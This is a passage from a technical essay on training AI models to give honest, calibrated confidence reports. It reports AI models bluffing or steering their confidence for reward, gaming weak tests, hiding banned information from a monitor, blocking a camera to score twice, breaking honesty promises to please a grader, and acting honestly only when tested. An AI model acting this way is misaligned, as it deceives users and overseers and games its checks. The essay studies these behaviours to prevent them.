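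Their remedy for the unsuspecting case is to limit how far one trade can move the price. An honest trader with moderate evidence soon makes a move smaller than the limit, which shows that they have nothing more to add. A manipulator who imitates extreme evidence needs more turns. The market therefore stops when only one trader has not yet made a move smaller than the limit, since that trader is probably the manipulator.

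In simulations with two to four traders, the manipulator was usually the last trader. With small limits, this happened more than 80% of the time in most settings. In the best cases, stopping early cut the price error by about 90%. The method worked less well when honest traders also tended to have strong evidence. It also assumes that honest traders don't plan ahead, so it offers little protection against informed traders who bluff.

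### Traders who can change the outcome

Employees who bet on their own project's deadline can also delay the project. In Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), Alice and Bob each receive a private signal and may trade once. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the market pays according to the average vote. Similarly, students in an earlier experiment traded on the ratings they would give their instructors.

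With a quadratic score and a starting price of 0.5, Alice can move the price to 0.75. Bob then moves it to 1, and both vote 1 regardless of their signals. Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625, which together are the most the market can pay out. Alice stops at 0.75 because at a higher price Bob would earn more by voting against her. At 0.8, for example, he would earn 0.04 by moving the price to 1 and voting with her, but 0.09 by moving it to 0.5 and voting against her.

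The final price is then perfectly accurate but carries no information about what the traders knew, because they chose it as the fixed point that paid them the most.

Honest voters who stay out of the market can prevent this collusion, but only if they are very common. Chakraborty and Das assume that Bob sometimes doesn't trade, and that when he doesn't, he votes according to his signal. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, the collusive equilibrium persists unless Bob stays out of the market more than about 95% of the time. Above that level, Alice's price matches the average vote she expects, and it also reveals her signal if her signal is informative about Bob's.

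Two coding agents that share a task and earn a score for forecasting its success could collude in the same way, by failing together. A reward for success makes that less attractive. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) model two employees who repeatedly choose how hard to work on a project and trade on whether it will succeed, with profits based on the quadratic score. They find that even a cost or reward for effort can keep forecasts honest.

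Both employees report honestly when the net reward or net cost of hard work falls within certain ranges, working hard if there is a reward and slacking off if there is a cost. Problems arise when hard work has no net reward or cost, because the employees' effort can then depend on trading profits. The result also assumes that each employee expects the other not to plan ahead, which rules out much of the bluffing described above.

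### Attempts to manipulate real markets

Early experiments suggested that markets correct themselves quickly. In a study published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about twelve minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within around twenty minutes.

Rhode and Strumpf made 15 random bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election. These bets made up about 2% of the trading volume. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. But with so few bets, the experiment could hardly have detected a small lasting effect.

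Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested manipulation in the laboratory. Participants had different information about the value of an asset, and half of them earned extra money if the median trading price was higher. Everyone knew that there were manipulators, but not who they were. Chen, Gao and colleagues report that the manipulators tried to raise prices, but that this had no significant effect on accuracy because the others accepted trades at lower prices.

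*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reached a different conclusion from a much larger field experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. For each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

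The effects were still visible after 60 days. Prices moved back relatively quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. The raised and lowered prices started 10 points apart, and Rasooly and Rozzi had chosen a sample large enough to detect a remaining gap of 3 points after a week. Prices moved back substantially less than the researchers had expected. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

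These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet, and the researchers left out any market in which the push would have cost more than about $2. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity, or a question that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave traders a second estimate to compare with the price.

Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest a reason. When eleven traders kept their own opinions, the price moved back only about 40% of the way, because they had limited money to bet against it. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, it did not move back at all. Similarly, a user can correct a model's stated confidence only if they have an independent estimate and don't simply accept the model's.

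In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which managers based decisions on market prices. The managers relied too little on the prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspecting manipulation also led to worse decisions, even when nobody had manipulated the market.

### When a model has someone to bluff

In the coin game, Alice profits from bluffing because Bob reacts to her report, he knows something she doesn't, and the market pays her to correct the mistake she caused. A conversation can have all these features. Suppose a deployment works only if both the assistant's code and the user's database are sound. Each has a 50% chance of being sound, and the assistant has checked only the code and the user only the database. They share a forecast of whether the deployment will work, which starts at 0.25, and the trainer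 rewards the assistant for each improvement it makes to the forecast's Brier score.

The assistant finds that its code is broken. If it says so and moves the forecast to 0, it earns 0.0625. If it bluffs by moving the forecast to 0.5, it loses 0.1875 at first. But half the time, the user knows that the database is sound and raises the forecast to 1, and the assistant earns 1 by correcting it to 0. Bluffing therefore earns 0.3125 on average, five times as much as reporting honestly.

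Bob eventually learns to distrust Alice, which limits how often she can bluff. A simulated user that stays the same throughout training never learns to distrust the model, so the model could bluff every time its code is broken. Training against such a user may therefore produce more bluffing than the equilibrium results suggest.

The trainer can remove the incentive to bluff by adding up the Brier scores of the assistant's own reports instead of rewarding improvements. A false report of 0.5 then adds a penalty of 0.25, and correcting the user earns no extra reward, as long as the user's reaction changes neither the outcome nor the later questions. Rewarding the assistant for the user's changes as well would also remove the gain from bluffing, but the rewards would then telescope, leaving no reward for honesty in the intermediate reports.

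A judge that reads the model's confidence before grading its answer creates a different problem. The model can benefit from misleading the judge without correcting it later, because its reward is the grade, just as the drug company's reward was vaccine sales. Making later reports count for less won't help if the judge decides after the first one. The simplest protection is to hide the confidence from the judge and score it separately against the outcome.

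Two models that take turns updating a forecast most closely resemble Alice and Bob. If both independently check the same finished answer, their evidence overlaps, and in theory each does best by reporting honestly early on. If one reads the code while the other inspects the data, and success requires both the code and the data to be sound, each model may gain by waiting or bluffing. Having each submit a single report before seeing the other's removes this opportunity.

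A model working alone has nobody to bluff, so it can't recover the score it loses on a false report by exploiting someone else's mistake. It may read its own earlier reports, but if they mislead it, its own score falls. It can still gain by misreporting in the ways described earlier that don't require deceiving anyone, such as steering.

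## Rewarding each report only for its own accuracy

Training credits a report with the scores of later turns, which rewards steering. Per-turn credit, also called myopic training, instead reinforces each report only by its own score.

### How per-turn credit works

At each turn, the trainer does the following:

1. Pause the conversation after the model has written its answer, but before it states its confidence.
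2. Sample several confidence reports from this one history.
3. Grade the answer once and score every report against that grade.
4. Subtract the group's average from each score, without dividing by the standard deviation.
5. Make reports with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.
6. Continue the conversation with one of the reports, and never add a later score to this turn's credit.

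All the reports in a group concern the same answer to the same question, so the subtraction removes the question's difficulty.

To see what this does to steering, let π(q | h) be the probability that the model reports q after history h, and let ∇ stand for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. If S_t is the score at turn t, crediting the whole episode moves the weights in proportion to

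(S_t + S_(t+1) + ... + S_T - baseline) × ∇ log π(q | h)

Per-turn credit keeps only the first score:

(S_t - baseline) × ∇ log π(q | h)

We now average over the reports the model might make. Anything that is the same for every report drops out, because the probabilities must still add up to 1 after the change. With the Brier score and a belief of p, the average per-turn update is

sum over q of [-(q - p)^2] × ∇π(q | h)

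With whole-episode credit and no discounting, it is

sum over q of [V(q) - (q - p)^2] × ∇π(q | h)

where V(q) is again the expected total of later scores after a report of q. The two updates differ only by V(q), which is the whole incentive to steer.

In the two-turn example, the model believes 0.6, and a false report of 0.7 brings an easy follow-up. Suppose it reports 0.7 with probability m and 0.6 otherwise. The update then changes the log-odds of reporting 0.7 by m(1 - m) times the difference in credit. For m = 0.5:

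| Credit | For reporting 0.6 | For reporting 0.7 | Push towards 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own Brier score only | -0.24 | -0.25 | -0.0025 |
| Whole episode, Brier score | -0.49 | -0.26 | +0.0575 |
| Whole episode, with correctness reward | 0.61 | 1.33 | +0.18 |

The incentive to report honestly is weak, so crediting a report with about 4% of the later reward, the same threshold as before, can reverse it. PPO can do this because its usual advantage estimate includes the predicted reward from the next turn onwards. To credit each turn only for its own reward, the trainer has to set the discount factor to zero.

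Per-turn credit also removes the incentive to exaggerate to end a conversation early, because avoiding later penalties no longer improves a report's credit. This works only if every report has the same weight. If the training code averages the updates within each episode, reports in short episodes count for more, and the distortion from outcome-dependent weights returns.

### Reports that change their own outcome

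Per-turn credit does not remove the incentive to influence the predicted event, because that influence affects the report's own score. In the earlier linear example, success has probability 0.5 + 0.3q after a report of q. Suppose the trainer samples reports of 0.8 and 0.9 and runs a separate continuation for each. After the report of 0.8, success has probability 0.74 and the expected score is -0.196. After the report of 0.9, success has probability 0.77 and the expected score is -0.194. Training therefore favours 0.9, although 0.8 is closer to the true probability of success in both cases.

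The result changes if the trainer continues from only one report and scores both against the resulting outcome. The report of 0.8 then scores higher on average, by 0.016 if the episode continues from 0.9 and by 0.022 if it continues from 0.8. A more predictable outcome helps both reports about equally, so subtracting the group average removes this benefit, much as the benefit cancels out between Hudson's competing predictors. When the sampled reports are close together, training moves them towards the fixed point, 0.714, instead of 0.875.

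Using a shared outcome also takes less compute, because each group needs only one continuation. It does not help if training rewards the agent's later actions for making its forecast come true.

### Reports and actions from the same weights

An agent's actions do need credit from later turns. Reading documentation, for example, helps only once the agent writes the code. A natural approach is to reward actions for the task's success and each report by its own score. Hathidara's reward is similar, but it also credits each report with the episode's success. If a report of low confidence led a human to step in and finish the task, training would reinforce that report.

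The credit for actions should leave out the Brier scores of later reports. Otherwise, training rewards the agent for choosing work with predictable results. If the reasoning before a report earns credit for the task's success, training can also favour arguments for whichever confidence level contributed to that success. To avoid this, the trainer can have the model reason about its confidence in a separate passage and credit that passage only with the report's own score.

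Even then, the same weights produce both reports and actions, so an update that improves the actions can also shift the reports. There is no general reason to expect these shifts to favour steering, but the Brier score only weakly corrects small ones.

### When selection between models restores the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that short-sighted training can still produce systems that change their own future inputs. Their main example is a news recommender that predicts what users will click. It can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

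They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Under per-turn credit, the incentive to steer is still present, but the method is meant to keep it hidden, so that the algorithm would not learn to steer even with enough capacity and training.

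Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of whether an algorithm keeps such an incentive hidden. In the one that closely resembles the two-turn conversation, a predictor forecasts two random numbers that average zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so the best forecast for both is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. The false forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected penalty now, but lets the predictor forecast the next first number without error.

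In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent trained only on its current reward should therefore defect.

Plain gradient descent passed the first test, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed the second with a discount factor of zero. Both often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had given up some reward earlier faced easier conditions when they were compared, so they survived. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons led to more failures.

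Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any population. In those runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated right after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher anyway. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating. A trainer could make the same mistake by estimating how well reports of 0.7 score across all conversations. If the model often exaggerates, it gets easier questions, and reports of 0.7 look good because the questions are easier. Comparing reports made after the same history avoids this mistake.

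A developer can add such a selection step without noticing, by training several models with per-turn credit and keeping the one with the best average score in live conversations. In the two-turn example, a model that happens to report 0.7 averages -0.13 per turn and an honest one averages -0.245, so the developer would keep the model that steers. Comparing the models on the same recorded histories would avoid this.

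Krueger and colleagues propose fixing this with context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment so that each learner's sacrifices benefit the next learner. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in a population of ten compared at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

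In a simulated news recommender, context swapping did not work well. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

In real products, one episode can similarly influence later ones, because users return and developers may use old conversations as new training prompts. Randomly assigning returning users to candidate models would be a form of context swapping, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on it alone.

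### What short-sighted training costs

Ignoring later rewards does little harm when training confidence reports, which only need to be accurate, but it can do a lot of harm when training actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained actions this way in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) and tried to limit the harm by adding an approval reward to each action's immediate reward. The approval reward is an overseer's estimate, made without observing the consequences, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

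The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward for something the designer did not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, both methods used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

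In the first environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests and then bad code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on held-out, high-quality tests.

In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When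 the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

This summary works much like a confidence report used for steering, since the model writes it early and it changes what a later step has to work with. MONA removed the hidden message without anyone having to detect it. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hidden version even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

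The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored twice. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval rewards pushed in a single box, as intended. When the approval was very noisy, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well.

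Farquhar and colleagues also tried an approval reward based on having a frozen model finish the loan task and scoring the resulting decision. The trained model learned to hide nationality in a way the frozen model could use. Similarly, V(q) would return to the update if the approval reward for a confidence report depended on how the rest of the conversation went. MONA still leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the approval itself, so the overseer should not see the confidence when approving an action. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as hard-coding the expected test results.

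MONA limits the agent's capability because the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 game in which experts first took move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo for a blunder. In January 2025, they advised against training the systems of the time with MONA and recommended better monitoring instead. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about the loss of capability in long tasks. Applying per-turn credit only to the confidence reports avoids most of this loss.

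### From incentive to behaviour

A model may not learn to steer even if steering is rewarded. In the update above, the push is proportional to m(1 - m). If the model reports 0.7 in only one of a thousand samples, the push is 250 times weaker than if it does so half the time. Longer conversations also add noise from the other scores. Rare behaviour can therefore stay rare for a long time, even when it would earn more reward.

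Steering could also arise without this kind of trial and error, if the model reasons about its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, as when a game-playing agent spun its boat in circles without any concept of reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it, which can also lead a model to behave exactly as intended. Per-turn credit stops training from reinforcing steering directly, but a reward-seeking model might still steer if it believed that the grader added up its scores over the conversation.

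In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader prefers. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one behaviour and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy should favour the behaviour that the grader prefers in its documents.

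They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

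Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. Preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results make reward-driven misreporting more plausible, especially since one of the tasks involved honesty, but they do not show that models misreport their confidence. The documents told the model what the grader would reward, whereas a model that steers would also have to infer how users react to its reports. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after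 reinforcement learning, and did not find it, so the tendency evidently depends on the model or its training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes and tests it across different training pipelines. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, which suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, even reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at first can dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

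Neither work is about confidence reports, but the toy model has an implication for them. A habit of reporting at least 0.7 increases reward only with users who respond by asking easier questions. Varying the simulated users would discourage that habit, but it could favour a model that predicts what each user will do. Limiting credit to one turn also does not ensure that the model will care only about that turn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that related motives are about as plausible as a focus on reward in the current episode, or more so.

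### A randomized test for steering

A trainer can test for steering by pausing a conversation after the model has answered and asking for its confidence many times from that same history. Each time, the trainer randomly decides whether the report will reach the person or program that picks the next question, and tells the model the decision. The answer and the evidence are the same either way, so an honest model should give the same average report. In the two-turn example, a model that steers would report 0.7 when the user will see the number and 0.6 when the user won't.

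The test works like checking a lender for bias by changing only the nationality on a loan application. It does not require knowing whether the answer is right, so it works on questions that nobody can grade. If the trainer lets the conversations continue and can grade the later answers, the same data also show whether the model can raise its later scores by changing its report. When users see the reports, the difference in later scores between reports of 0.7 and 0.6 estimates V(0.7) - V(0.6). When the reports are hidden, the difference should be close to zero.

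A model might report higher confidence to users for reasons other than steering, for example because people prefer confident assistants. To distinguish these, the trainer can use two simulated users and describe both to the model. One asks easier questions after high-confidence reports, and the other does so after low-confidence reports. Steering should raise reported confidence with the first user and lower it with the second, whereas a general tendency to sound confident would raise it with both.

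If reports from the same history have a standard deviation of 0.15, about 35 samples per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 3,500 samples per condition. The trainer should repeat the test on many histories and look at each type of user separately, because exaggeration in some cases can cancel out understatement in others.

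The test misses a model that has learned to exaggerate whether or not anyone sees the report. To catch this, the trainer can compare, on the same histories, two sets of models that differ only in whether the simulated user saw their reports during training. If the models whose reports were visible give systematically higher or lower numbers, visibility caused the difference.

A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested and report honestly for that reason. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, some models treated them as a trap and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators would want. Fine-tuning, which they also used, offers a way to avoid this. Researchers could train one copy of the model on invented documents saying that users see its confidence before asking their next question, and another copy on documents saying that users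 never see it. They could then test both copies with the same prompts.

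## Experiments with conversations and tool-using agents

Language models become worse calibrated during conversations even when nobody has rewarded them for misreporting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured this with ECE@T, the expected calibration error of the answers given at turn T across many conversations. They asked three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters factual questions, then sent persuasive messages urging each model to change its answer. The models' stated confidence had a higher ECE at the second turn in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, together with those of a separate predictor called MTCal:

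| Model | Stated confidence: turn 1 | Turn 2 | MTCal: turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The persuasion changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and confidence did not fall to match. The average probability that Llama assigned to the words of its own answer was no more reliable. When this average rose between the two turns, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of cases.

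These messages were drawn at random, so they gave no evidence about whether the answer was right. Real users probably object more often when an answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives its answer a 0.7 chance of being right, and users object to 60% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones. After an objection, its confidence should fall to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.18), or about 0.44. Good calibration under random objections therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration with real users.

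### Calibrating each turn separately

Pooling all turns can hide calibration errors. If a model always reports 0.7 and is right 90% of the time at the first turn and 50% at the second, its pooled ECE is 0, although it is off by 0.2 at each turn. MTCal therefore targets the error at each turn separately. It is a small neural network that takes the language model's internal state as input and outputs a confidence, leaving the language model unchanged. Its ECE stayed below 0.10 at both turns in all nine combinations. A version trained on the pooled error had an ECE of 0.21 for Llama at the second turn on TriviaQA, compared with 0.02 for MTCal.

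MTCal's confidence reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than you might expect from these numbers. For training, Zhang and colleagues group the answers at each turn by the probability the language model gave to its own words, and use each group's accuracy as the target. Every answer in a group has the same target, so training doesn't teach the network to tell right answers from wrong ones within the group. On TriviaQA, Llama's pooled ECE was 0.09 with the raw word probabilities and 0.03 with MTCal, but the Brier score improved only from -0.22 to -0.20.

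Results for later turns also need caution because the researchers ended each conversation once the model changed its initial answer. The third turn, for example, includes only conversations in which the model had kept that answer until then. An ECE that stays low over five turns therefore describes a shrinking set of answers, increasingly limited to those the model is least likely to change.

### Early confidence and eventual failure

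An early prediction of whether a run will fail is useful to an agent's controller. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested such predictions with five open-weight models, ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on research questions that required many web searches. The agents stated a confidence with every search or page visit. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

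Confidence at the end of a run had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps. Combining several signals didn't help.

The agents were also far too confident:

| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Success rate | 31% | 31% |
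| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |

At both points, the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate. This can happen only if average confidence was too high in every group, so the overconfidence was not limited to a few extreme reports.

The early signal is weak partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs and averaged 8.5 switches per run. In one example, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador reported 70% and 65% confidence while trying searches that it soon gave up. It seems to have been rating its current search, and even if those ratings were reasonable, they could be useless as estimates of its chance of eventually finding the answer.

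Early confidence was more informative in coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a command line, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so early mistakes are harder to recover from. The agents did switch approaches less often on Terminal-Bench than on BrowseComp.

An observer can identify the halfway point of a run only after the run has ended. If failed runs last longer, their halfway reports come later, when an honest agent may already have lowered its confidence. The halfway results could therefore make early confidence look more useful than it would be to a controller watching the run live. The result on research tasks was weak despite this possible bias, which makes it more convincing, though the agents had not been trained to forecast their eventual success.

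### Acting on low confidence

Li and colleagues also compared two ways to use the confidence reports. One restarts the task when the final confidence is below 0.9 and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. The other interrupts a run when confidence drops below 0.8 and makes the agent reconsider. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy on all three benchmarks for both models tested.

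The method of interrupting a run comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) and uses prompts without any training. The agent keeps its earlier confidence reports and their explanations in its context. When its reported confidence falls below the threshold, the agent discards the planned action, generates three alternatives, and picks one by combining their confidence with how often they agree.

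The same work evaluates a whole run by reducing its series of reports to one number (the last report, the average or the minimum) and comparing that number with whether the run succeeded. In ALFWorld, the simulated household that Hathidara also used, the method lowered the ECE of the last report from 0.31 to 0.17 and that of the minimum from 0.26 to 0.09.

The minimum suits reports about single steps, since one bad step can ruin a task, but it is misleading for forecasts of the final result. The agent in the earlier example has an honest belief that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.9 or 0.1 after a check. Its last reports are perfectly calibrated. When the belief rises to 0.9, the minimum is still 0.5, although those runs succeed 90% of the time. In the other runs, the minimum is 0.1, which matches their success rate. The ECE of the minimum is therefore 0.2, and rewarding a well-calibrated minimum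 would push this agent to misreport.

Both interventions also make what happens next depend on the agent's reported confidence. An agent rewarded for finishing the task could understate its confidence to get three more ideas or another attempt. The agents in these experiments weren't trained with such a reward, but adding reinforcement learning for task completion to the same set-up would create this incentive.

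### Predicting success from the run or from internal states

Other methods estimate confidence without asking the agent for it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* computes 48 features from the probabilities of the words an agent writes during a run, such as how those probabilities change between steps. A logistic regression then predicts success from these features. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this method had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence. The AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall rather than from better distinguishing the runs that would succeed.

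*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compares this approach with predictors that read the model's internal states. One of them averages the states at the points where the agent chose its actions, then fits a logistic regression. Across three open-weight coding models and three kinds of task, a predictor based on internal states had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in all nine combinations. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model writing database queries:

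| Source of the estimate | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability, recalibrated | 0.62 | -0.197 | 0.018 |
| Features of the whole run | 0.74 | -0.176 | 0.052 |
| Internal states at actions | 0.84 | -0.144 | 0.055 |

The weakest predictor has the lowest ECE. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on command-line tasks is a more extreme case. Its recalibrated word probabilities reached an ECE of 0.006 but had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Their Brier score was -0.175, about the same as the score from always reporting the 22.5% success rate.

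The comparison did not include the agent's stated confidence, so it doesn't show that internal states work better than asking the agent. The predictor also uses all the actions of a finished run, so the result doesn't show how well it would work early in a run.

Reading internal states has an advantage that these scores don't measure. The language model isn't rewarded for the predictor's output, so training doesn't encourage the model to distort that output. This advantage is lost if a trainer uses the predictor's output in the model's reward.

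### One final report after using tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* is one of the experiments that train the agent itself. Before training, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at how tools affect a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured its average confidence on questions that it got wrong under all three conditions:

| Questions (tool) | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
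|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it, but only to just under 90%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but they tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the type of question could explain part of the difference.

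Their training method, Calibration Agentic RL (CAR), has the agent search as often as it likes, then give an answer and one confidence report. They tried the RLCR reward, a version with the Brier score at a third of its weight, and a new "margin-separated" reward. The baseline was an agent trained for correctness alone. These are the results on Natural Questions for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Reward | 3B: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | 7B: accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
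|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | -0.52 | 61.1% | 0.36 | -0.37 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | -0.09 | 65.2% | 0.22 | -0.24 |
| Brier score at weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | -0.31 | 67.7% | 0.28 | -0.29 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | -0.30 | 69.3% | 0.24 | -0.26 |

The margin-separated reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but the resulting confidence reports were still poor. Always reporting the agent's accuracy as its confidence would have scored better than the trained reports for both models, at -0.25 for the smaller and -0.21 for the larger.

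RLCR halved the smaller model's accuracy. The larger model's accuracy held on Natural Questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions not used in training. These drops are surprising because RLCR passes the test for rewards that make trying worthwhile.

A possible explanation, suggested by the scores, is that the small model trained with RLCR reports only 0 or 1. Its ECE would then equal its Brier penalty, since both would be the share of answers for which the report was wrong. The two numbers agree to three decimal places on all three datasets. On Natural Questions, the results fit a pattern in which the model reports 1 on 31% of questions and is right on 71% of those, and reports 0 on the rest and is never right. This pattern implies an AUROC of 0.941, which is the measured value. The same calculation matches the AUROC on the other two datasets.

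RLCR gives a model no reason to try on questions it would usually get wrong unless the model can report confidence between 0 and 1. If it reports 1, an attempt with chance p of being right earns 2p - 1 on average, which is negative for p below one half. If it reports 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0. Under the other two rewards, a right answer earns something even at zero confidence, so trying is still worthwhile.

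CAR uses GRPO. If the researchers kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the resulting bias could explain both the all-or-nothing confidence reports and the lost accuracy. The earlier RLCR models were trained without that division and mostly kept their accuracy. Xuan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that right and wrong answers earn the same reward when the reported confidence is zero. The two explanations are compatible, since the equal reward matters most when reports are stuck at 0 or 1.

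### Is the margin-separated reward proper?

For a report of q, the margin-separated reward pays

right answer: 1 + b1 × (1 - (1 - q)^2)

wrong answer: -b2 × q^2

where b1 and b2 are positive coefficients. Apart from a constant payment for right answers, this is the Brier score with weight b1 on right answers and b2 on wrong ones. By the earlier formula for weights that depend on the outcome, the best report for a belief of p is

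q = b1 p / (b1 p + b2(1 - p))

The reported confidence equals the belief p for every p only if b1 = b2. If b2 is twice b1, a belief of 0.6 leads to a report of 0.43, and if b1 is twice b2, it leads to 0.75. Xuan and colleagues require only that both coefficients be positive and do not state the values they used, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the reward was proper.

If both coefficients equal b, the reward simplifies to

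(1 + b)y - b(q - y)^2

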